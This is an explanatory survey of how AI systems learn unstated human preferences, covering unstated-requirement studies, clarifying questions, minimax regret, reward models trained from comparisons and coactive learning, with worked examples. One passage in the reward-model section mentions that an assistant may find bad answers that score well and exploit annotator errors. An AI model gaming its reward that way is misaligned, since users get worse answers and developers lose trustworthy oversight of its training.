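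Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot ignores everything outside its objective, but people who work under incomplete contracts do not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Custom and the courts supply the terms that the contract leaves out, and both parties rely on this when they sign.

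A simple rule against disturbing anything would not be an adequate substitute. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to predict what a community would object to in a particular situation. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models, which learn many norms from their training text. They also warn that norms vary, so a model that suggests a bar for the evening may be giving bad advice in a place that prohibits alcohol.

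This is a strong reply to the theorems, because they concern features that carry no weight at all. Even a rough weight helps a lot. If the recommender gave diversity and well-being half the weight they deserve, true utility would end at 19.0 instead of 14.1. So the practical question is how often a model's defaults give reasonable weight to things people leave out.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected the requirements from real prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of models' errors, and kept those that at least one of three people considered important. They then wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements and checked how often the models met the other half.

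In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. The best of the three models, o3-mini, reached 44.7% overall. The much stronger models released since would probably meet more of the unstated requirements.

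A model's defaults can also change without warning. Yang and colleagues found that one minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Across updates, models were almost twice as likely to get much worse at an unstated requirement as at a stated one. A traveller can complain about a bad itinerary, but a company whose product depends on a default may not find out that it has changed.

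Models do better when the unstated need can be inferred from the request. *AURA* (2026) tests agents on 100 questions that leave the person's actual need unstated. For example, someone who asks where a person is may want to know whether that person is available. An agent built to infer the need scored 0.804 out of 1 for addressing it, compared with 0.223 for one that took the question literally. But an ordinary agent without the inference step scored 0.733, so most of the improvement came from general ability. The test covered needs that a sensible listener could guess, not personal tastes.

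In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave AI agents a harder test, with 205 tasks on a simulated phone. In one task, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. The agent has to switch to mono sound and centre the balance, or each of them will miss part of the audio. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of tasks. Many failures occurred because agents acted without first checking settings or calendar entries that would have shown them what to do.

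That percentage is a poor estimate of how often ordinary requests go wrong, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every task that all the models they tried could pass, and they did not let agents ask questions. Still, almost everyone would want both people to hear the podcast, so unusual tastes did not cause these failures. Better or more careful models should be able to avoid them.

### What people gain by writing more

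Experienced users of AI do not seem to trust it to fill gaps in their instructions. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to describe a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. Participants gave the colleague a goal and left the rest to the colleague's judgement, but gave the AI step-by-step instructions, lists of sources and rules about when to stop and check in. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick something powerful but very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to choose something simpler.

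Petridis and colleagues did not have anyone carry out the projects, so the extra words show only what people believe AI needs. Some of them were probably unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found that models already met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' real prompts without being told to. More words also cannot help when the writer has not yet settled on an outcome. One participant said that people often have no clear picture of what they want at the start. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI should first produce a rough draft or try a small version of the project, so that people can react to something concrete.

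Adding unnecessary instructions can make a model less likely to follow the necessary ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state raised Llama's overall score by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

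Rule files for coding assistants are a real-world example of long specifications. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 software projects, with and without the rule files that the projects' developers had written. With the files, the success rate was 2.4% higher on average, which could easily be due to chance, and costs were up to 19% higher. Files that the agents generated themselves increased costs by a similar amount and, if anything, slightly lowered the success rate.

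The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. This may be partly because projects that use uv are more likely to mention it, but agents also used such tools more when they had a file than when they had none. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent could not learn from the project itself, such as unusual conventions. They measured success by whether the code passed its tests, so the files may have had unmeasured benefits, such as making the code match the developers' preferred style.

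Even very long specifications leave room for dispute. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document about how its models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

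The researchers then gave three AI judges the full document and asked whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted the same principle differently. Zhang and colleagues also found principles that contradict each other. The researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, so judges would presumably agree more often about everyday ones. But the results suggest that writing a term down does not make it verifiable, and that each new principle can conflict with existing ones.

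### Which preferences can defaults supply?

Defaults work best for preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as not wanting an assistant to delete the only copy of a file. Some needs differ between people but are recorded where a system can look them up, such as in a phone's accessibility settings. General knowledge is less useful for local conventions. Knowledge of all the common Python package managers may not be enough to predict which one a particular team prefers, but the team can specify it in one line.

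Taste is harder, partly because systems rarely ask about it. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) compares AI interviewers that try to find out what users want from software. Two simple ones scored below 0.01 out of 1 at bringing out unstated preferences about style. An interviewer with a structured guide to what to ask scored 0.55 on style, still lower than its scores for content (0.64) and interaction (0.74). An interviewer that never asks about style has to fall back on a default, such as a popular design, which may not suit the user.

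A more intelligent assistant could not fully solve this problem. Suppose two travellers send an assistant the same request, and it knows nothing else about either of them. One dislikes a certain connecting airport, and the other would rather save a few dollars by changing planes there. Any trip the assistant proposes to both will be wrong for one of them. If only one traveller in ten minds the airport, the best default is to propose the cheaper trip, and even an assistant with a perfect model of travellers in general would get it wrong for that traveller.

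## How do questions and reward models find out what people want?

If an assistant cannot tell from a traveller's request whether she minds a certain connecting airport, it can ask her. She will answer only so many questions, so the assistant has to choose them well. Developers who train a reward model have a similar problem, because annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a system might give.

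### Choosing the next question

Suppose the cheapest trip connects through the airport in question, and the alternative connects elsewhere but costs $60 more. Avoiding the airport might be worth $0, $20, $40 or $150 to the traveller, and the assistant treats these four values as equally likely.

The assistant can measure its uncertainty as *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each type. Entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely types, 1 bit for two, and 0 when one type is certain. For each question it might ask, the assistant works out how each type would answer and how much entropy each answer would leave. It then averages these remaining entropies, weighting each by the probability of that answer. The current entropy minus this average is the question's *expected information gain*.

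| "Would you pay this much more to avoid the airport?" | Types who say yes | Entropy left after yes | Entropy left after no | Average left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $40 and $150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $60 | $150 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| $200 | None | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The assistant therefore asks about $30. If the traveller says yes, the assistant rules out the first two types, gives the other two a probability of 50% each, and repeats the calculation to choose its next question.

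People sometimes give the wrong answer, so a sensible assistant does not rule out any type completely. If it expects her to answer correctly 90% of the time, a yes raises the probability of the $40 and $150 types to 45% each and lowers that of the others to 5% each. The question then yields only 0.53 bits of information.

### Questions that change the decision

The $30 question gives the most information, but the $60 question is more useful. The assistant only has to choose between two trips, and the more expensive one is worth buying only if she would pay at least $60 to avoid the airport. Asking about $60 is therefore enough to choose the trip, even if it leaves open whether she would pay $0, $20 or $40.

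*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) takes this into account by using the *expected value of information*, which is how much a question improves the final recommendation on average. If the assistant asks nothing, it should book the cheap trip, since changing at the airport costs the traveller $52.50 on average and avoiding it costs $60. The $30 question would reduce her average loss to $35, and the $60 question would reduce it to $30, so the questions are worth $17.50 and $22.50.

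*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) shows that learning someone's weights can be very different from learning what to do. It compares 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the car's behaviour fell into a few clusters, because very different weights often produced the same driving. A system that tries to learn every weight precisely will therefore waste some of its questions.

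Sometimes a system can ask and recommend at once. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that when a question asks someone to choose from a list of items, the best list to recommend is also the best list to ask about under several common models of how people choose.

### Minimax regret

Both of these criteria need a probability for each type of traveller, which a new service may not have. *Minimax regret* needs only a list of the types that are possible. *Regret* is the utility a person loses when a system acts on what it has learned so far instead of on her true preferences. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define the criterion in three stages, where U is the set of utility functions that fit her answers so far:

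- The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) for any u in U.
- The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available alternative.
- The minimax-regret choice is the option with the smallest maximum regret.

In the example, the cheap trip has a maximum regret of $90, because a traveller who would pay $150 to avoid the airport could have done so for $60. The more expensive trip has a maximum regret of $60, because someone who does not mind the airport would waste that amount. Minimax regret therefore selects the more expensive trip, although the cheap one is better on average. Its guarantee does not depend on probabilities, but this means it would make the same choice even if only one traveller in a million would pay $150.

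The same criterion can be used to choose which question to ask. After the $30 question, the largest possible regret is $20, for a traveller who would pay $40 but gets the more expensive trip. After the $60 question, the largest possible regret is zero. Working this out for every possible question is slow when there are many features, so Braziunas and Boutilier use a shortcut. They take the current best choice and the alternative that could beat it by the most, then ask about the unknown value that could narrow that gap the most.

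They tested this on a car-rental problem with 26 features and about 61 billion possible combinations. Most of their strategies cut the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Simple comparisons between two partial descriptions of a car worked well for about the first ten questions, but then the system needed harder questions involving probabilities. But the users were simulated, and few real people would answer 40 questions to rent a car.

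Proving that a choice is good also takes more questions than finding it. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a system found a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions but needed more to show that the plan was near-optimal. *UCP-Networks* (2013) points out that a system that chooses one question at a time may never ask two questions that are useful only together.

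### Why a very informative question can be hard to answer

A question may look informative only because the system assumes that people can answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that is learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the one the person prefers, and it asks whether they would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. An accurate answer would eliminate half of the possibilities, since anyone who likes slower speeds should say 4.9 and anyone who likes faster ones should say 5.1, but in practice nobody can tell the two apart.

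A popular method called volume removal favours questions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible about what a person wants. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its highest score to a question with two identical options. Researchers had still obtained good results with the method because their software usually failed to find that useless question.

Information gain avoids the problem if the system has a realistic model of human error. The gain can also be written as

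information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | preferences),

where H is entropy. The first term measures how unsure the system is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the preferences she might have. A good question is therefore one that the system cannot predict but the person can easily answer.

Suppose users follow the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, and half of them prefer each option. If each user's preferred option is better by 0.1 units of utility, they will choose it only 52.5% of the time, and the question will yield about 0.002 bits of information about which option the user prefers. If it is better by 3 units, they will choose it 95% of the time, and the question will yield about 0.72 bits.

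Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people who watched simulated tasks and 12 who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two tasks where they also compared the final results, they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Easier questions probably helped the robot learn because people made fewer mistakes when answering them.

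This solution depends on knowing which questions people find hard. The noisy-choice rule treats a question as hard if the options are almost equally good, but a shopper may also struggle because she has never heard of one of the fabrics.

### Letting a language model ask

The older methods need a fixed list of features and questions, but a language model can make up new ones. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The model lists hypotheses about what the person has in mind and discards any that contradict her earlier answers. It then writes several questions, predicts how each hypothesis would answer them, and asks the one with the highest information gain.

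In the game of 20 Questions, for example, the model has to guess a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain if the model knew who the person was, so the question's gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but the gain is only 0.01, because even knowing that the person is Elvis Presley would barely help the model predict the answer, and 0.88 bits would remain. Choosing questions by their gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with telling the model to ask good questions.

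Li and colleagues tested a simpler approach, which they call generative active task elicitation (GATE), on 388 people. GPT-4 interviewed some of them, choosing its questions without any explicit calculation. It asked open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or questions about examples it had made up. Other participants wrote a description of what they wanted. Everyone had up to five minutes. GPT-4 then used the transcript or description to predict how the person would judge a set of new cases.

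| Task | What GPT-4 predicted | Result for open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing articles | Which of 16 articles the person would want to read | Significantly better than written descriptions and labelled examples |
| Moral judgement | In which of 28 situations the person would accept stealing a loaf of bread | About as good as written descriptions |
| Email addresses | Which of 54 strings the person would accept as a valid address | Significantly better than written descriptions |

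Only the article task included a comparison with labelled examples, for which participants rated real news articles. The scores also favoured faster methods, because they averaged the improvement in GPT-4's predictions over the five minutes. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions, the interviews usually still did better, but many of the differences were no longer significant, so much of the benefit came from learning the same things sooner.

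Participants generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge examples. People who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

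The interviews did not noticeably change what people wanted. On each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written down their preferences on their own, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Some interviewers asked poor questions. Mixtral, a smaller model, learned that one person liked post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else. When the person suggested talking about running instead, it asked about articles on how running builds resilience in emergencies.

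Newer systems also have trouble deciding how much to ask. *Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, tested three coding agents on vague software requests from simulated users. Each agent could ask a limited number of questions before predicting what the user would choose on up to 80 design decisions. Gemini CLI tended to stop asking early and misjudge many of the decisions. Claude Code and Cursor CLI often used up all their questions, but the later ones helped little and sometimes made the written specification worse.

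### When the user has no answer yet

An interviewer can only draw out preferences that the person can state. Saracay and colleagues measured how much this matters using CoShop, in which AI agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly. At first she knows only a few of her preferences, and she becomes aware of the others only through a question, an example or an explanation, depending on the feature. After up to five turns, the agent recommends five items, and she picks one using only the preferences she is aware of by then. The pair succeeds if she picks the target.

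Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper discover them. The highest success rate any model achieved with discovery in any of the three catalogues was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes.

In a second comparison, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features. The gap shows how much of the difficulty comes from preferences that questions alone cannot uncover. Even the shoppers who could answer any question did not reveal all their preferences in five turns, partly because GPT-5.2 asked poor questions. It used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said.

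All five models showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. They also described their examples poorly, often repeating the features the shopper had asked for instead of mentioning new ones. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Telling people more about the options they are looking at may therefore be an easy way to help them find out what they want.

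CoShop probably exaggerates how badly such agents would serve real shoppers. The pair fails if the shopper picks a different sweater she would have liked just as much, and the catalogues contain 26,000 to 40,000 items. The program that detects which features a question refers to was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have had no effect. But CoShop's shoppers never forget a preference or change their minds, which makes them easier to help than real people.

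### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A system that has already learned something from a person can ask about what it has not yet learned. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She avoids a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug gets to another person. A robot that assumes her demonstrations reflect all her preferences may conclude that she does not mind the mug passing close to people, and will then need several questions just to correct this mistake.

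Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to detect which features a person taught a robot poorly, based on how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the rest, and assumes that objects such as an apple on the table are irrelevant. It then selects questions by information gain, which is how much it expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. Since it is now most uncertain about the poorly taught features, it shows the person pairs of movements that differ in those features. It can also tell the person what to focus on when comparing them.

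In simulations, correcting the robot's beliefs improved its behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information-gain questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. The benefit is greatest early because the ordinary method eventually corrects the robot's mistaken beliefs too.

Twelve people then answered questions with and without each of the two components. Both the corrected beliefs and the hints about what to focus on improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. But the researchers made the test easier by telling the robot which feature was poorly taught, so it could not make a wrong diagnosis. They also told participants which preferences to teach the robot, so the study measured how well people could convey assigned preferences rather than their own.

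The hints made questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them. One said they liked balancing the features themselves. The simulations suggest that this balancing is useful, because if people look only at the distance to another person, the robot cannot learn from their answers how to trade that distance off against the distance to the laptop. With one poorly taught feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined.

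### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models also learn from choices between pairs, but usually from choices that other people made earlier. Developers often use them for *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the score comes from human feedback instead of a hand-written formula.

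Let r(x) be the score that the reward model gives to output x. With two options and β = 1, the noisy-choice rule says that a person chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

For each comparison, the developers calculate the *loss*, −ln P(chosen over rejected). It is close to zero if the model confidently predicted the choice, and large if the model confidently predicted the opposite. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

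Suppose a very simple reward model scores trips on two features, with a weight of 2 for arriving on time and 0 for using the disliked airport. An annotator sees two trips that both arrive on time, and chooses A, which avoids the airport, over B, which uses it. The model scores both at 2, so it gave her choice a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. A standard training step changes each weight by

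step size × (1 − P) × (feature of the chosen trip − feature of the rejected trip).

With a step size of 0.5, the airport weight changes by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.25. The model now scores A at 2 and B at 1.75, gives her choice a probability of 56%, and has a loss of 0.58. After many such comparisons, the weight settles where the predicted probability matches the share of annotators who choose A. If 73% do, it settles near −1.

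Real reward models are large neural networks without a short list of named features, but they learn from the same loss. Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes similar answers more likely if the score is high and less likely if it is low. Because no person has to review these answers, developers can train the assistant on far more of them than annotators could judge.

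This also means nobody notices if the assistant finds bad answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant, since the reward model is most reliable on answers like those the annotators saw. They can also collect new comparisons as the assistant changes. Neither measure helps if the annotators misjudge answers, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that a system may learn to exploit such errors.

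### What pooling loses

A single reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked for it. Suppose half of users prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and each group chooses the length it prefers 88% of the time. Annotators drawn equally from both groups will then choose short answers half the time. The model learns to score short and long answers equally, even though every user prefers one or the other.

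Pooling can also favour a mild majority over a minority with much stronger feelings. Suppose seven in ten people prefer answers with jokes by 1 unit of utility, and the other three prefer answers without jokes by 5. The first group chooses the joking answer 73% of the time and the second group less than 1% of the time. Together they choose it in 51% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. But jokes lower average utility by 0.8 units (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5), if one person's units are comparable with another's. Each comparison records only which answer a person chose, so once someone almost always chooses the same way, stronger feelings barely affect the data.

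More annotators would not solve either problem, because the model would only estimate the same average more precisely. The model would need data on who made each choice.

### What personalised reward models recover

A *personalised reward model* scores an answer for a particular person. Training a separate model for each person would take too many comparisons, so a common design learns a few scoring functions from everybody's choices and then estimates how much weight each person gives to each function. In the example about length, the model would learn from the whole group that some people like short answers and others like long ones. If a new user then chose the short answer twice, the probability that she prefers short answers would rise from 50% to 98%.

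An experiment with simulated film viewers suggests that a few choices can reveal much of what someone wants when the relevant features are known. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, gave each viewer hidden weights for eight features of films. A program asked each viewer to compare ten pairs of films, chosen for how much it expected to learn from the answers, and then recommended one of 40 other films. Its recommendations scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the viewer's favourite and random picks would average 0.5. A small language model trained to imitate the program improved from 0.50 to 0.10, but the skill did not carry over to a different kind of task.

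These viewers had fixed preferences and cared only about the eight features. A real viewer might hate films in which a dog dies. If none of the shared scoring functions reflects this, no combination of them will, however many choices she makes. Personalisation can recover differences among people in the training data, but it will probably miss a preference that almost nobody else has.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

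When the annotator chose trip A over trip B, the weight for arriving on time did not change, because both trips arrived on time and the difference between them on that feature was zero. A million comparisons between punctual trips would not change it either. Merker and colleagues likewise point out that comparing two of their robot's movements provides no information if the movements agree on every feature the person is attending to.

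A person's choice also depends on which features she notices. Merker and colleagues replace the single reliability number β with one for each feature, and set it to zero for any feature she ignores. For example, an annotator who compares two itineraries on price may not notice that they use different airports. Her choice then gives no information about which airport she prefers.

If two features always change together, the model cannot learn which one matters. Suppose every trip that avoids the airport is also faster. Each time the annotator chooses such a trip, both weights change by the same amount, even if the annotator cares only about speed. The model will predict choices between similar trips well, but it may give the wrong score to a slow trip that avoids the airport.

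If a simple reward model starts with a weight of zero for a feature, and none of its training comparisons vary that feature, the weight will stay at zero. The proxy objective then omits the feature, and a system that optimises that objective hard enough may sacrifice it. A neural network may do better by generalising from related features, but the comparisons cannot show whether it has generalised correctly.

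Developers can reduce the problem by deliberately showing annotators pairs that differ in a neglected feature, as Merker's robot does, but they first have to realise that the feature matters. Some differences, such as length and tone, appear by chance whenever a system writes two answers to the same request, but others may never appear. For example, annotators who compare written itineraries will not reveal how they feel about an assistant that buys the ticket without asking.

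## How does a system learn from a correction?

A traveller may not think to tell her assistant in advance that it should ask before buying a ticket, but she can still object when it buys one without asking. The assistant then has to revise its estimate of what she wants. How it does this depends on whether she says what is wrong, gives it a better version of its work or, if it is a robot, physically pushes it.

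### Objections as separate preferences

In example critiquing, people react to the options a system shows them. Faltings and colleagues store each objection as a *soft constraint*, a preference that raises or lowers an option's score without ruling it out. An option's utility is the weighted sum of its scores on all the constraints stored so far.

In their example, someone choosing between four apartments starts with three preferences. She wants to pay no more than 700, so each apartment scores 700 minus its price, with a weight of 1. She wants at least 30 square metres, so each scores its area minus 30, with a weight of 20. She works in the centre and would rather live in the suburb of Morges than in Renens, so the centre scores 2, Morges 1 and Renens 0, with a weight of 100.

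| Apartment | Price | Area (m²) | Location | Minutes to a bus | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 25 | Centre | 12 | −100 + 20 × (−5) + 100 × 2 = 0 |
| 2 | 600 | 24 | Renens | 15 | 100 + 20 × (−6) + 100 × 0 = −20 |
| 3 | 900 | 30 | Morges | 8 | −200 + 20 × 0 + 100 × 1 = −100 |
| 4 | 800 | 35 | Renens | 2 | −100 + 20 × 5 + 100 × 0 = 0 |

She will only accept an apartment with a utility above 0, so something has to change. Faltings and colleagues describe three possibilities:

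- She realises that Morges has the best school for her children and adds a preference for it with a weight of 200. Apartment 3 rises to 100.
- She decides that space matters more to her and raises its weight from 20 to 30. Apartment 4 rises to 50.
- She notices that apartment 4 is very close to a bus and adds a preference, worth 100 points, for being less than three minutes from one. Apartment 4 rises to 100.

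In each case, she keeps her other preferences the same, but the apartment she ends up with depends on what she happens to notice. If she thinks of both the school and the bus, apartments 3 and 4 tie at 100.

An ordinary utility function could produce the same rankings, but it would merge her two remarks about location into one number for each place, such as 300 for Morges. If the school then closed, she would have to work out again what Morges was worth to her. With separate constraints, she can just delete the one about the school. Separate constraints also let her state her preferences in any order and change her mind about one without answering questions about the rest.

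Example critiquing therefore lets her change her goal, as long as she remembers to delete preferences she no longer holds. But she can only express preferences about features the designers included. If they had left out the distance to a bus, she could not have asked for it. Designers also choose standard scoring rules, such as counting every extra franc equally, which will not fit everyone, so the system shows several good options instead of one. According to Viappiani and colleagues, the chance that such a list contains her true favourite does not depend on the size of the catalogue, but it drops quickly as she adds preferences.

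### Examples that prompt new objections

Some critiquing tools keep no record of past objections and look only for an option that fixes the latest complaint and is similar to the current one. Viappiani and colleagues show how this can fail with the example of a student looking for somewhere to live.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
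| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

A renter asks a rental search tool for a low rent. She also wants an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but doesn't say so. Option 4 would suit her best. The tool shows her option 1, and she objects to the furniture. It shows her option 3, and she objects to the distance. It then shows her option 7, because that is also an apartment, and she objects to the rent. The tool goes back to option 3, so she never sees option 4. A tool that stored her objections would go from option 1 to option 3 and then to option 4.

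Memory does not help with objections she never makes. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only models that weigh about 3 kilograms, and never think to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add *suggestions* to the list. A good suggestion is an option that is likely to become the best if she adds one more preference, even though it is not the best according to what she has said so far.

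To find such options, they estimate the chance that a new preference would make an option a contender, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every respect she has mentioned and better in one. Option 4 currently loses to options 1 and 2 because they are cheaper. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the student has an unstated preference about each of the other three features. If she has one about furniture, it is equally likely to favour either kind, so it helps option 4 half the time. Viappiani and colleagues use the same figure for the type of accommodation. A preference about distance helps only if she wants to live within some limit, and that limit lies between 5 and 17 minutes. They put the chance of this at 20%. The chance that at least one new preference helps is

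1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 49%.

Option 3 scores 45%, option 2 scores 12.5%, and the others score almost nothing. Option 5 scores zero because she can get everything it offers for less. A tool designed to offer variety might well suggest it anyway, since it differs most from option 1. Option 6 is the closest to the university, but it costs 100 francs more than option 4 and saves only three minutes.

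Viappiani and colleagues tested several ways of choosing suggestions on simulated users and a catalogue of 160 student lodgings. Each user had seven preferences and stated one at the start. Showing options with extreme values, such as the shortest distance, uncovered only slightly more of the other six than showing random options. Showing varied options uncovered more, and the method above uncovered the most. However, the simulated users revealed a preference exactly when it would make one of the suggestions the best option, as the method assumes people do. The simulation therefore shows only that the method works if people behave this way. Testing whether they do requires trials with real users, which Viappiani and colleagues also ran.

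### Learning from a slightly better version

People often correct something without explaining what was wrong with it. Someone who ignores the film a website recommends and rents another has shown which of the two she prefers, but not why. She might have liked a third film even more. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) worked out what a system can learn from such corrections.

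In each round of *coactive learning*, the system proposes the option with the highest utility according to its current weights, and the person may return a better one. Let φ(x) be the list of option x's feature scores and w the list of weights, which all start at zero. After each correction, the system updates its weights:

w ← w + φ(corrected) − φ(proposed).

The system raises the weight of each feature that the corrected version has more of than the proposal did, and lowers the weight of each feature it has less of. A simple reward model learns in almost the same way, except that it changes the weights less when it already predicted the person's choice. The main difference is that developers choose the outputs annotators compare for a reward model, whereas a person making a correction supplies the better option herself.

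The traveller's true weights are 2 for arriving on time and −1 for the disliked airport. The table describes each trip by these two features, so (1, 0) is a trip that arrives on time and avoids the airport. The example assumes that whenever trips tie, the assistant happens to propose the worst of them.

| Round | Trips available | Proposed | Corrected | Change in weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
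| 1 | All four kinds | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (+1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | All four kinds | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (+1, +1) | (2, 0) |

In round 1, she picks the first punctual trip she finds, although a better one is available. In round 3, she accepts the airport she dislikes because it is the only way to arrive on time. Both features change at once, so the assistant wrongly raises the airport's weight from −1 to 0. One more correction like the one in round 2 would bring the weights to the correct values, (2, −1).

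### How good do the corrections have to be?

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of a correction by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Corrections are *α-informative* if

u(corrected) − u(proposed) ≥ α × (u(best) − u(proposed)),

where u is the person's true utility and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. In round 1, the traveller went from a trip worth −1 to one worth 1, when the best was worth 2. She gained 2 out of a possible 3. Her other two corrections achieved the full improvement, so all three are α-informative with α = 2/3. The system does not need to know α.

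If every correction meets this standard, the average regret over T rounds is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where w* is the list of true weights, ‖w*‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and R is the greatest length that φ(x) can have. If some corrections fall short, or even make things worse, the limit rises by the total shortfall divided by αT. Occasional mistakes therefore matter less and less, but regular ones can keep the regret from falling to zero.

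The proof first bounds how fast the weights w can grow. The system always proposes the option that scores highest under its current weights, so the corrected version never scores higher. Each update therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, so after T rounds its length is at most 2R√T.

Second, the sum of each learned weight times the corresponding true weight equals the total utility gained from the corrections. In the example, this sum is 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 4, and the three corrections gained 2, 1 and 1. The sum cannot exceed the product of the lengths of the two weight vectors, so it is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Since each correction gains at least a share α of what was possible, the total regret is at most this amount divided by α. Dividing by T gives the result. If the proposals stayed bad, the gains would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed the limit, which grows only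 in proportion to √T.

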